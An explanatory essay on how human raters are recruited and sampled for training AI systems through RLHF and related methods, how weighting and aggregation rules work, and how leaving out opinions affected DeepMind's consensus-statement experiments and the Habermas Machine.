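# Who supplies the human judgements that train AI systems: sampling representative groups and the effect of leaving people out

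## Whose judgements train an AI system, and how people are sampled

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model writes fluently, but it does not reliably do what a user asks, and it can produce abuse or dangerous instructions. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage they call alignment, to favour responses that people judge to be better. Those judgements have come from paid raters, survey respondents, users and members of deliberating groups, who are always a tiny fraction of the people who will use the model or be affected by it.

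The choice of raters can determine the answer when people disagree, as they do about whether a joke is offensive or how blunt medical advice should be. It hardly matters for tasks such as checking whether 17 is prime.

### From a judgement to a model

A rater is anyone whose judgements of AI outputs a developer records. Usually, the rater reads a request and two responses and picks the better one. A collection of these choices is called preference data. Some developers ask for rankings instead to save time. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documents, describes how OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses at once for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI then split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine ranked responses yielded 36 comparisons.

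Next the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a person will like a given text. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden quality score r, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

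If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices. The language model then generates responses to new requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

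The formula has no term for who the rater was. If 63 raters in 100 prefer A, the fitted gap is about 0.53 whether the other 37 are spread randomly across groups or all belong to one religion.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Meta and Alibaba, among others, have adopted, does without a separate reward model. It replaces r with β log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant that controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. Training on the same comparisons raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler to engineer, but it relies on the same human judgements and still takes no account of who supplied them.

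Human judgement can also enter training through written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of rules and a language model judges which of two responses better fits a rule. This moves the human judgement from the raters to whoever writes the list. Judgement is still needed because principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a tired, unfocused user who asks for health advice. Being accurate, referring people to experts and keeping patients calm are all good principles, but each ranking of the three favours a different response. They call the freedom to decide between principles "alignment discretion". They found a great deal of it in two publicly available safety datasets, and raters often used it arbitrarily.

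Raters' judgements also depend on the instructions they are given. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the technical literature calls these judgements "human preferences", although project managers and clients with power over the raters often choose which values come first. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data. Meta told the people writing example responses for its Llama 2 model to put harmlessness first when a request was risky. These people would have produced different data under the other company's instructions, so who they are is only part of what shapes a model.

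### Where people drop out

Between the public and the finished dataset lies a chain of steps, and people disappear at each of them.

Sampling starts with the target population, the people whose views the developer wants the data to reflect. This could be US adults, all users of the product, or everyone the product affects. A developer that never specifies a target population can't check whether its raters represent it.

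The rater pool is narrower, consisting of the people a project can reach, such as the members of a crowdwork site. Someone outside the pool has an inclusion probability (the chance of being selected) of zero, and no later adjustment to the data can recover that person's opinion.

Researchers then invite people to take part, and only some respond. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a study built on a German-language web survey, reports the counts at each stage. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a site whose members take part in paid studies, and invited 6,032 eligible members. Of these, 1,260 started the survey, 45 left early, and the platform removed 14 who ran out of time. The remaining 1,201 finished, about one in five of those invited. A low response rate doesn't bias a result by itself. If the other four-fifths would have answered in the same way, the only loss is precision, but nobody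 has their answers to check this.

A representative sample can also become less representative when participants drop out. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) surveyed 3,187 US residents who matched the adult population on age, sex and ethnicity. A week later, the researchers invited the same people to check greenhouse-gas figures suggested by an AI. Fewer than the required 2,750 returned, so the researchers added other US members of Prolific and ended with 2,784 participants. This procedure did not guarantee that the final group still matched the population on the three attributes.

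Quality checks remove more people, and who they remove depends on the check. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how closely they agreed with its own researchers on which content was sensitive and which responses were better. Anthropic, in its early work, took the most prolific workers from a crowdwork site and did not filter them by agreement. A reading comprehension test screens out people who can't do the job, but an agreement test also screens out dissenters, which makes the remaining data look consistent. Some filters remove answers instead of people. OpenAI dropped ties, and Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest available preference, so neither dataset records indifference.

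The judgements that are kept still have to be combined. If every comparison counts equally, raters who complete more comparisons have more influence. In the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the median rater completed 26 conversations, but some completed many more. Someone with 260 conversations would have ten times the median rater's weight simply because they had more time to take part. The rule for combining different people's judgements also matters. A majority vote gives a 51–49 split and a unanimous choice the same label, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that training on such labels rewards a model equally for being decisive in both cases. Other rules, known as social welfare functions, combine individual scores into a group score in ways that can better protect the people who lose out.

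### Ways of drawing a sample

A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to recruit, such as volunteers from a crowdwork site. It is cheap and good enough for many purposes, but nobody knows how likely each member of the population was to be included.

Simple random sampling gives every member of a population the same known chance of being selected, which lets statisticians calculate a margin of error for the result. It requires a list of the population to draw from, and no list exists of everyone a chatbot affects.

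In stratified sampling, researchers divide the population into groups, called strata, and select people at random from each. This prevents chance from leaving a group underrepresented, and researchers can deliberately sample extra people from a small group.

Quota sampling resembles this but lacks the random draw. The researcher sets a lower and an upper limit on how many participants may have a given attribute, then fills the places with whoever volunteers. The sample might contain the right number of women over 60 but still misrepresent them, because those who volunteered are all unusually fond of online surveys. Sortition, the selection of a panel by lottery, usually combines quotas with a random draw.

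"Representative" is an incomplete description, because a representative sample matches the target population on stated attributes and possibly on no others. For the Swiss surveys in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), the researchers set quotas for age, gender and language region. The survey company then weighted the answers on those three attributes, education and political orientation. With the quotas alone, the researchers could fairly have called the sample representative even if it leaned towards graduates or one side of politics.

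### Weighting, with a worked example

Weighting repairs an unbalanced sample after the fact by letting some people's answers count for more than others'. In the simplest version, which statisticians call post-stratification, each person in a group gets the weight

w = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the sample)

Suppose 80% of a pool of 1,000 raters are graduates, while graduates make up 40% of the target population. Each rater says whether they approve of a certain response.

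| | Raters | Share of pool | Share of population | Weight | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 800 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 70% |
| Others | 200 | 20% | 60% | 3 | 35% |

Without weights, 560 graduates and 70 others approve, which is 630 people or 63%. With weights, approval is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 35% = 49%, so weighting alone turns the majority into a narrow minority. If the same shares described a preference for response A over response B, a reward model fitted to the raw data would score A 0.53 above B. A model fitted to the weighted data would score A 0.04 below B, and training would push the language model very slightly towards B.

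The correction makes estimates less precise. When 200 people have to represent 60% of the population, any chance quirks in their answers are multiplied by three. The loss of precision is reflected in the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate.

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights sum to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000. Their squares sum to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. So n_eff is 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500, half the actual sample size. The usual 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), rises from about 3 points to 4.4. The 95% interval around the weighted estimate is therefore roughly 45% to 53%. The weighted data show that the population is close to evenly split and that the clear majority in the raw data came from the make-up of the pool, but they don't show that most people disapprove.

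Even this is too generous, since the margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled. Weighting also assumes that the non-graduates in the pool think like those outside it. If 50% of those outside would approve, true approval is 58%, so the unweighted majority was correct and weighting has wrongly turned it into a minority. *Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (2025), a survey of more than 18,000 people by the software company JetBrains, weighted the answers in several steps but still warned that some bias might remain, because loyal JetBrains customers may have been more willing to finish the questionnaire.

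In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether any of this carries over from surveys to trained models. They started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled as offensive or not, and imagined a population in which half the people were quick to take offence and half were slow to. A balanced dataset had six labels from each group per tweet. To create a skewed one, they deleted three of the six labels from the easily offended group. Their correction method, PAIR, applies the weight formula above and then copies the under-represented group's labels until the proportions match the population.

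They trained a small text classifier on each version. The skewed data worsened calibration, which is the match between the probability the classifier assigns to a tweet being offensive and the share of people who find it offensive. The error grew with the difference between the two groups. Copying the missing group's labels brought calibration back to about the level of the balanced data. The versions hardly differed on the F1 score, a standard measure of whether the yes-or-no verdicts are right, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen little effect from the choice of raters.

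For hate speech, a label that applied to just 16.7% of cases, PAIR helped only on the tweets where people were most evenly divided. The two groups were also artificial, and a tweet classifier is much simpler than a chatbot. The experiment supports weighting only as an easy way to correct known imbalances.

### Why small groups stay uncertain

Even a perfectly representative sample can include too few people from a small minority to measure their views accurately. In a random sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 3% of the population contributes about 30 people. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the whole sample, but about 18 for those 30. If 60% of them approve of a response, the approval rate across the whole minority could be anywhere from the low forties to the high seventies, so the sample is too small to show whether most of the group approves.

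To get the minority's margin down to 3 points by proportional sampling, a researcher would need about 33,000 people. A stratified sample can be much smaller. With 300 people from the minority and 700 from everyone else, the minority's margin falls to under 6 points. For estimates about the whole population, the researcher then weights each of the 300 down to 0.1 and each of the others up to about 1.39. This reduces the effective sample size to about 740 and increases the overall margin from 3.1 points to 3.6, which seems a small loss. But somebody has to decide in advance which minorities deserve the extra places, because there aren't enough for all of them.

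### Two questions to keep apart

Researchers can test whether the result depends on who is included by repeating the exercise with different people. Sometimes it doesn't. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), researchers had 550 raters choose the preferable action in short everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario and about 23,000 judgements in all. Raters picked the action that showed a particular trait at a consistent rate across all the recorded demographic groups. For that task, a pool skewed only on the recorded attributes would probably have done little harm.

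Repeating the exercise cannot show whether the change is unfair. A Polish chatbot trained on the judgements of Polish speakers will differ from one trained on everybody's, yet few people would object to leaving out those who can't read the responses. Calling the 63% in the worked example unfair requires the further premise that non-graduates should count in proportion to their numbers. That premise is plausible for a chatbot offered to the general public, but not for a tool that only radiologists use.

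Leaving people out can be unfair even if it doesn't change the results. Suppose a developer excludes everyone over 65 and the results happen to be the same as they would have been with them included. People over 65 can still complain that nobody asked them. Their complaint is about legitimacy, which a procedure has when it gives people, including those who lose, reason to accept its result. Comparing outputs can't detect a lack of legitimacy.

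### What developers disclose about their raters

People outside a company need to know who its raters were to answer even the empirical question. Chalkidis read the public documents for six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He graded the information they gave on ten questions from 0 (none) to 4 (complete). Only GPT, Claude and Llama ever had high-quality documentation, and only for early versions. Later releases came with less information or none.

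Early reports about raters are dated, but they show what developers can disclose. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI reported using about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Just over half were in Southeast Asia and 17% were in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a degree. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", not to human values at large. Anthropic's raters that year were all in the United States; 68% were White, and more than 70% had a degree.

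Chalkidis found nothing from OpenAI on how it hires, selects or trains raters for GPT-4 and later models. For Gemini, Google said it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but didn't make clear whether these include preference data. For Gemma and Qwen, he found no information on raters at all. Chalkidis puts less weight on trade secrecy, an obvious explanation, than on three others: companies now devote their reports to new capabilities, they may have little new to say about human feedback, and AI-generated data have replaced much of the human data. If the last were the full explanation, the missing information would matter less, but the most recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents in his survey don't make clear whether training uses human preferences at all.

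*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure. On the twelve items about how a company acquires its data, the average was 31%. OpenAI scored 8%, Anthropic 25% and Google 33%, while IBM scored 100%, so commercial pressure does not make openness impossible. These scores are only a rough guide to disclosure about raters, because the twelve items also cover web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data. One item covers how the people who produce data are paid, where they are and what labour protections they have. No item covers their age, education or politics, so a company could get a perfect score without revealing whose opinions its model had learned from. In 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document that accompanies the model's release, still included a section on crowd workers, which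 was less than a page long.

Academic researchers disclose more, but they often leave out useful details. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to audit 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. Researchers stated how they had recruited people in 90.4% of tasks. They reported the raters' language proficiency in only 24.0% and any training in 18.7%, and they often left out demographics. They consistently reported less when people were judging a model's outputs than when people were building a dataset. Readers cannot check steps that a paper leaves out, although Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that an omission does not prove the researchers skipped them.

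Fuller documentation of raters is feasible. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes how raters were recruited for the preference data. Some were members of the consortium that developed the models. A contractor chosen by competitive tender supplied the others, who had to pass a test before training began. In the test, they scored model responses for accuracy, safety, fairness and quality of language.

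## A consensus statement written without some members' opinions

Researchers can't normally ask the people missing from a dataset what they think of the result. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which they could. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a system that takes the written opinions of a small group and drafts a consensus statement, meant to win the agreement of as many members as possible. The researchers sometimes withheld one or two opinions from the system without telling the group. All the members then rated the statement, including those whose opinions had been withheld.

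The system ran on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Chinchilla was large for 2022 but is much less capable than current models, and its prompt had room for only a handful of opinions. Leaving out opinions might have a larger or smaller effect with a newer model. Some of the reasons why omission matters are arithmetical, however, so they hold for any model.

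### How the system wrote a statement

The researchers wrote 152 questions about British public policy, such as whether to renationalise the railways, and used Chinchilla to generate 3,500 more in the same style. After they removed questions likely to draw extremist or discriminatory answers, 2,922 remained. They kept some topics out of training so they could test the system on unfamiliar subjects.

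Across training and evaluation, 3,211 people in the UK took part in 746 groups, for an average of £15 an hour. Before writing anything, each participant rated their agreement with a blunt version of the question, such as "We should renationalise the railways". The researchers used these ratings to measure how divided each group was at the start. Everyone was on the same side in about half of the rounds (one group answering one question), and the rest had at least one dissenter.

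Each member then wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla drafted 16 statements based on the question and the opinions. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and a social welfare function combined these predictions into one group score per draft. The members read the draft with the highest group score and rated it from 1 to 7 for agreement and, separately, for quality.

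Unlike the standard Bradley-Terry model, this reward model scored a statement using the participant's written opinion as well as the question, so the same statement about tax could score highly for one participant and badly for another. The researchers trained the model on each participant's own ratings. A participant who rated six statements supplied 15 pairs, less any ties.

They also trained Chinchilla to write better drafts by showing it statements with an average quality rating of 6 or more. They ignored agreement at this stage because filtering by it could have taught the model to avoid certain positions altogether, and the selection step needed varied drafts to choose from.

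Groups preferred the finished system's statements more than 70% of the time to those from a Chinchilla model that had been given a suitable prompt but had not been fine-tuned. Participants also preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion by another member 65% of the time. This comparison slightly favoured the model, because members had written their opinions to state a view, not to win agreement. Rounds that had started out divided were a harder test, and in 40.8% of them the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

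### Turning several scores into one

Bakker and colleagues chose their social welfare function from a family called the isoelastic functions. If uᵢ is the utility of person i, meaning how much that person would agree with the statement, and n is the number of people, the group's score is

W_α = [ (1/n) × (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) ]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W₁ = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), for α = 1

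The number α sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality. At α = 0, the formula is the ordinary mean. This is the utilitarian rule, under which a large gain for one person can make up for another's loss. As α increases, low scores pull the result down more. At α = 1, the formula is the geometric mean, or Bernoulli-Nash rule. As α approaches infinity, only the lowest score counts. Bakker and colleagues call this the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. They used the ordinary mean in their main system.

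To see how these rules behave when somebody is missing, suppose the system has to choose between two statements for a group of five, and each member's ratings are their utilities. Four members would rate statement A 6 and statement B 5. The fifth would rate A 1 and B 6.

| Statement | Ratings counted | α = 0 (mean) | α = 1 | α = 2 | α → ∞ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all five | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1 |
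| B, all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5 |
| A, without the fifth | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B, without the fifth | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When all five members' opinions are counted, B wins under every rule. It leads by only 0.2 points under the mean but by four under the Rawlsian rule, because that rule protects the worst-off member. If the system never receives the fifth member's opinion, A wins under every rule, by 6 to 5. Choosing A instead of B raises the other four members' ratings by one point each and lowers the fifth member's from 6 to 1.

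The Rawlsian rule's choice flips along with the mean's because the rule uses the lowest score among the people counted. Once the fifth member is left out, the lowest score for A is 6. Raising α doesn't help either, because when everyone counted gives the same rating, the formula returns that rating whatever α is.

Choosing a rule from outside the isoelastic family wouldn't solve the problem. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a chapter of the textbook from which Bakker and colleagues took the family, Moulin treats this kind of efficiency as separate from questions of distribution. With all five members counted, both A and B are Pareto optimal, so the group needs a view about fairness to choose between them. If one member is left out, the other four all prefer A, so the choice no longer seems to involve fairness.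 Any rule that respects a unanimous preference must then choose A, however much its designers care about minorities.

### What happened when the researchers left opinions out

The example is deliberately extreme. To find out how much leaving out opinions mattered in practice, Bakker and colleagues used an evaluation with 530 participants in groups of five. Some statements drew on only three or four of a group's five opinions.

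The researchers wanted to know whether the system used the group's opinions. It could instead earn high ratings by writing sensible, bland statements that almost anyone would accept. In that case, members whose opinions were left out would like the statements as much as members whose opinions were included. If the statements were tailored to the group, the included members should agree with them more.

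For each statement that left somebody out, the researchers subtracted the excluded members' median agreement rating from the included members' median. The average difference was 0.47 points on the 7-point scale, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.73. Bakker (2023) confirmed in a lecture that this was a 95% interval. The whole interval is above zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The system did use the opinions it received, and people agreed less with statements written without theirs.

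Quality ratings hardly differed, with a gap of 0.10 (interval −0.05 to 0.25), and the difference between the agreement gap and the quality gap was statistically significant (p = 0.0036). This comparison helps to rule out the explanation that the excluded members were simply harsher raters, because harsh raters would probably have given lower quality ratings too. The excluded members seem to have agreed less with the statements while finding them about as well written as the others did.

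The check matters because Bakker and colleagues don't explain how they chose whose opinions to omit. If they didn't choose at random, part of the gap could reflect some other difference between the included and excluded members. The quality ratings make a large distortion of this kind less likely, but they can't rule it out. For instance, the excluded members might have held less common opinions without being any harder to please on style.

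### How much a gap of half a point means

The 0.47-point gap is modest, about 8% of the six-point range of the 1-to-7 scale. Bakker and colleagues wrote in the paper's abstract that excluded members "were more likely to dissent", but the analysis compared levels of agreement and did not count dissenters. Someone who moves from strong to mild agreement widens the gap without dissenting.

An average can also hide a lot of variation. A gap of about half a point could mean that every excluded member agreed half a point less. It could equally mean that one statement in ten had a gap of five points, as statement A does in the example, while the other nine had none. These patterns would call for very different responses, because the first is a small nuisance for everyone left out, while the second is serious for a few people and harmless for most.

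The gap probably varied between rounds, because about half of them began with everybody on the same side. A member whose opinion was left out of one of those rounds probably lost less, since the others had probably made similar points. If the gap was zero in those rounds, it would have to be about 0.9 points in the divided rounds to produce the overall average.

The gap also reflects more than what excluded people lost. With fewer opinions to reconcile, the system can write a statement that the remaining members like more, which widens the gap further. In the five-person example, the fifth member rates B one point higher than everyone else does and A five points lower. The gap therefore changes by six points, because the fifth member loses five and the others gain one. A cleaner measure would compare the same person's ratings of statements written with and without their opinion.

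For representation, the main limit is that the researchers left out individuals rather than social groups. When one person is left out, someone who remains often shares their view. Suppose that 20% of participants hold a certain view and that groups of five form at random. If the system ignores one person with that view, there is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one of the other four also holds it and argues for it. If it ignores two people, the chance that at least one of the remaining three holds it is 49%. If a recruitment method misses everyone with that view, the chance is zero. Leaving out a whole group should therefore do more damage than leaving out scattered individuals, but the experiment did not test this.

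Comparing included and excluded members also can't show where in the system the damage occurs, because an opinion can influence the result both when Chinchilla drafts the statements and when the reward model scores them for each member. If omission mainly affected the drafts, a developer would need to get the missing opinion into the prompt. If it mainly affected the scoring, a rough prediction of the missing person's preferences might recover much of the loss.

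### Why the choice of rule made no visible difference

Bakker and colleagues ran an additional evaluation comparing the statements produced by the utilitarian, Rawlsian and Bernoulli-Nash rules. Although the rules differ sharply in whom they protect, they found no reliable difference in the members' average agreement or in the agreement of the least satisfied member.

The researchers' explanation is that the utilitarian system was already taking account of minority views, since it had raised both the lowest rating in the group and the average compared with the simpler systems. This is plausible, particularly because all three rules selected from drafts that a single model had written from the same opinions. If one of the 16 drafts was best for both the average member and the least satisfied member, every rule would select it. The researchers added that they couldn't conclude from these results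 that different rules lead to different behaviour.

Another possible reason is the reward model. In an example from Bakker's lecture, three people score one statement −10, 9 and 10, and another statement 0, 3 and 5. The first ranks higher under the utilitarian rule because it has the higher mean (3 against 2.7), but the second ranks higher under the Rawlsian rule because it has the higher minimum (0 against −10).

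Now suppose the first score in each list belongs to the same person, and both of that person's scores rise by 20, to 10 and 20. The gap is still 10, so the reward model makes the same prediction about which statement this person prefers and fits the training data equally well. The utilitarian choice doesn't change, because both means rise by the same amount. But the minimum is now 9 for the first statement and 3 for the second, so the Rawlsian rule switches to the first.

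Training on pairs of statements rated by the same person therefore shows only which statements each person likes more, and by how much, not who in a group is worst off. Bakker and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed, for simplicity, that scores were comparable between people. Unlike the utilitarian rule, the Rawlsian rule depends on knowing each person's baseline. If the reward model often misidentified the least satisfied member, the Rawlsian rule would sometimes have prioritised the wrong person, which could help explain why it did no better.

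In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) tried to account for the worst-off member while the statement is being written. They represented each member by a language model prompted with that member's opinion, and measured how well a text suits a member by the probability that the member's model assigns to it. Their main method builds a statement a word or a few letters at a time. At each step, it scores each partial draft by how well it suits the member it suits least, and keeps the four drafts with the highest scores.

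They scored the results by perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under a member's model, and took the worst (highest) score in each group. These worst scores averaged 2.87 for their method, 6.35 for writing four complete drafts and picking the best, and 9.67 for a version of DeepMind's later system, which adds a round of criticism by the members. On this measure, considering the worst-off member during writing worked clearly better than choosing among finished drafts.

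Their method did not have this advantage in every test. When they used a different language model and allowed 50 complete drafts, the best draft scored 7.43 and their own method 7.84, where lower is better. A separate AI judge, ranking the statements on behalf of each member, also ranked the best of 50 higher. So the simple approach of Bakker and colleagues, writing several drafts and selecting one, may need more drafts rather than a new way of writing them.

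Models produced all of these scores, and no people rated the finished statements. When Blair and Larson checked their measure against 42 people's ratings of abortion policy statements, the correlation was positive but, in their words, "still somewhat low". They also didn't run their method with a utilitarian target for comparison. Their results therefore don't change the 2022 finding. Neither study showed that people are happier with statements chosen to suit the worst-off than with statements chosen to suit the average.

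Blair and Larson also give a formal guarantee for lotteries over several possible statements. A lottery is in the "core" if no subset of members could do better with its proportional share of the probability, where one person in five controls a fifth. The lottery that maximises the product of the members' expected utilities, in effect the α = 1 rule, is always in the core.

In the five-person example, choosing A for certain fails the test because the fifth member gets 1 from A, while a one-fifth chance of B would be worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the fifth member is left off the list, A passes, because the other four members all like A best. The guarantee is mathematically sound in both cases, but it covers only the people on the list.

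Including a member's opinion does not guarantee that it will influence the statement either. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, observed that DeepMind's later system tended to disregard criticisms that differed from those of the rest of the group.

### A narrow pool and a confident "we"

Bakker and colleagues recruited participants through a crowdsourcing platform and accepted only people in the UK, because the questions concerned British affairs. They warned that this made the participants less diverse and limited how far the findings would generalise. The statements might also reflect the biases of the kind of people who signed up, and any that Chinchilla had learned from its original training data.

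The study probably understates the harm of leaving people out, because its participants came from a narrow pool. The researchers suspected that their participants were similar enough to inflate the general level of agreement, and the more alike people are, the less it matters whose opinion is left out. The 0.47-point gap is between included and excluded participants who had all joined the same platform and accepted the same job. People who never join such platforms may differ more from the included participants than the excluded ones did, but the study did not show them the statements.

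Participants rated every statement twice, and before training the reward model the researchers also removed the ratings of people whose two sets differed too much. This check is fairer to dissenters than one that compares people's ratings with the researchers' own, since a person can disagree with everyone else and still be consistent. But it excludes the ratings of people who were unsure or who changed their minds on a second reading.

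The researchers also worried that people may partly judge whether they agree with a text by how well it is written, or the reverse. Confident and authoritative writers could then gain extra influence over the consensus, which could deepen existing power imbalances between social groups even when the system receives everyone's opinion.

They also warned that somebody could present a consensus statement as unanimous when it wasn't, or use it to justify an action the group had never supported. The system writes in the first person plural, which makes this easy.

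An example in the paper, picked at random from the divided rounds, shows the problem. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and the system worked from three opinions. One participant wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third thought the limits were mainly fine.

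The system's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then called for stricter enforcement near schools and more public education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. This included the second participant's request for enforcement and turned the first participant's reasons into a topic for education. But the statement left out that two of the three participants had asked for at least some limits to be lowered.

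## The Habermas Machine: consensus statements revised after criticism

The speed-limit group had no way to object to the statement written in its name, but DeepMind's next system let people do so. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, which drafts a consensus statement, collects group members' written criticisms and then revises it. The researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

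A round of criticism might restore a point that the first draft dropped, but it can't help people outside the group, because they never see the draft.

### From private opinions to a final vote

Participants usually worked in groups of five and never spoke to each other. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, every member privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The system returned several draft statements, which the members rated and ranked. Each member then wrote a private criticism of the winning draft. The system used the opinions, the criticisms and that draft to write revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. Each question took about 15 minutes, and participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

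The system chose each draft that people saw by simulating an election. A fine-tuned Chinchilla wrote 16 candidate statements, and a much smaller reward model used each member's opinion and, in the second round, their criticism to predict how they would rank the candidates. The system then combined the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one by a majority wins. If no candidate does because the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), the rule compares the strength of chains of victories.

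The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates. Suppose three members favour a reform and two oppose it, and the system has written three versions of a statement supporting it but only one against. If everyone had a single vote, the three supporters might each choose a different version, and the opposing statement would win with two votes. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, so each supporting version beats the opposing statement three to two.

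Rankings remove the need to assume, as the 2022 system had to, that one person's score means the same as another's. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up to the *Science* article, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call that assumption questionable and add that it could reward people who exaggerate.

But rankings also discard information that can protect a minority. In the earlier five-person example, four members slightly preferred statement A, but B won on the mean because the fifth member strongly preferred it. A ranked election picks A by four votes to one, because it counts the fifth member's strong preference the same as anyone else's mild one. The dissenter can do better only if the system writes a candidate statement that the others like too, and the criticism stage gives the dissenter a chance to prompt one.

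Blair and Larson found a similar limit when AI models stood in for the group's members. In their version of the Habermas Machine, raising the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50 did not clearly improve the result for the worst-served member. That member's perplexity score, where lower is better, was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50.

### Whether the criticisms improved the statements

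In the three main cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first draft 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they saw it last and had put work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote criticisms, then ranked some statements that the system had written using the criticisms and some that it had written without them.

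The statements written with the criticisms ranked higher, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for length (an effect of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.12). This comparison is cleaner than the 2022 one between included and excluded members because the same people judged both kinds of statement at the same stage. Neither harsh raters nor participants' pride in their own effort can easily explain the difference. The criticisms evidently contained useful information that the opinions did not.

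However, the result is for whole groups, so it doesn't show which members benefited. In a group split four to one, the majority writes four of the five criticisms. A revised statement could rank higher because the dissenter now finds it tolerable, or because the other four got the wording they wanted.

### Measuring the minority's weight in the text

To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used text embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Theirs had 768 numbers per text. For each question they embedded a plain "yes" statement, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and its "no" counterpart. The line between the two served as a scale of positions. If x is the embedding of any text, a that of the "yes" statement and n that of the "no" statement, one way to write the text's position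 is

p(x) = (x − n) · (a − n) / |a − n|²

This gives 0 for the "no" statement and 1 for the "yes" statement. The researchers then modelled the position of each consensus statement as a weighted average of the members' positions:

p(statement) = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with no weight below zero and all weights adding up to 1

The minority weight is the sum of the weights of the minority's members. For example, if four members have a position of 0.8 and the fifth has 0.3, a statement at 0.7 lies a fifth of the way from the majority to the dissenter. The dissenter's weight is therefore 0.2, an equal share for one person in a group of five. If the revised statement is at 0.65, the weight rises to 0.3. The researchers estimated the weights by regression over many statements, separately for each kind of split, and averaged the results.

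"Minority" here means the less popular side within one group, based on the ratings members gave before they deliberated, not an ethnic or religious minority. A person could be in the minority in their group while agreeing with most of the country.

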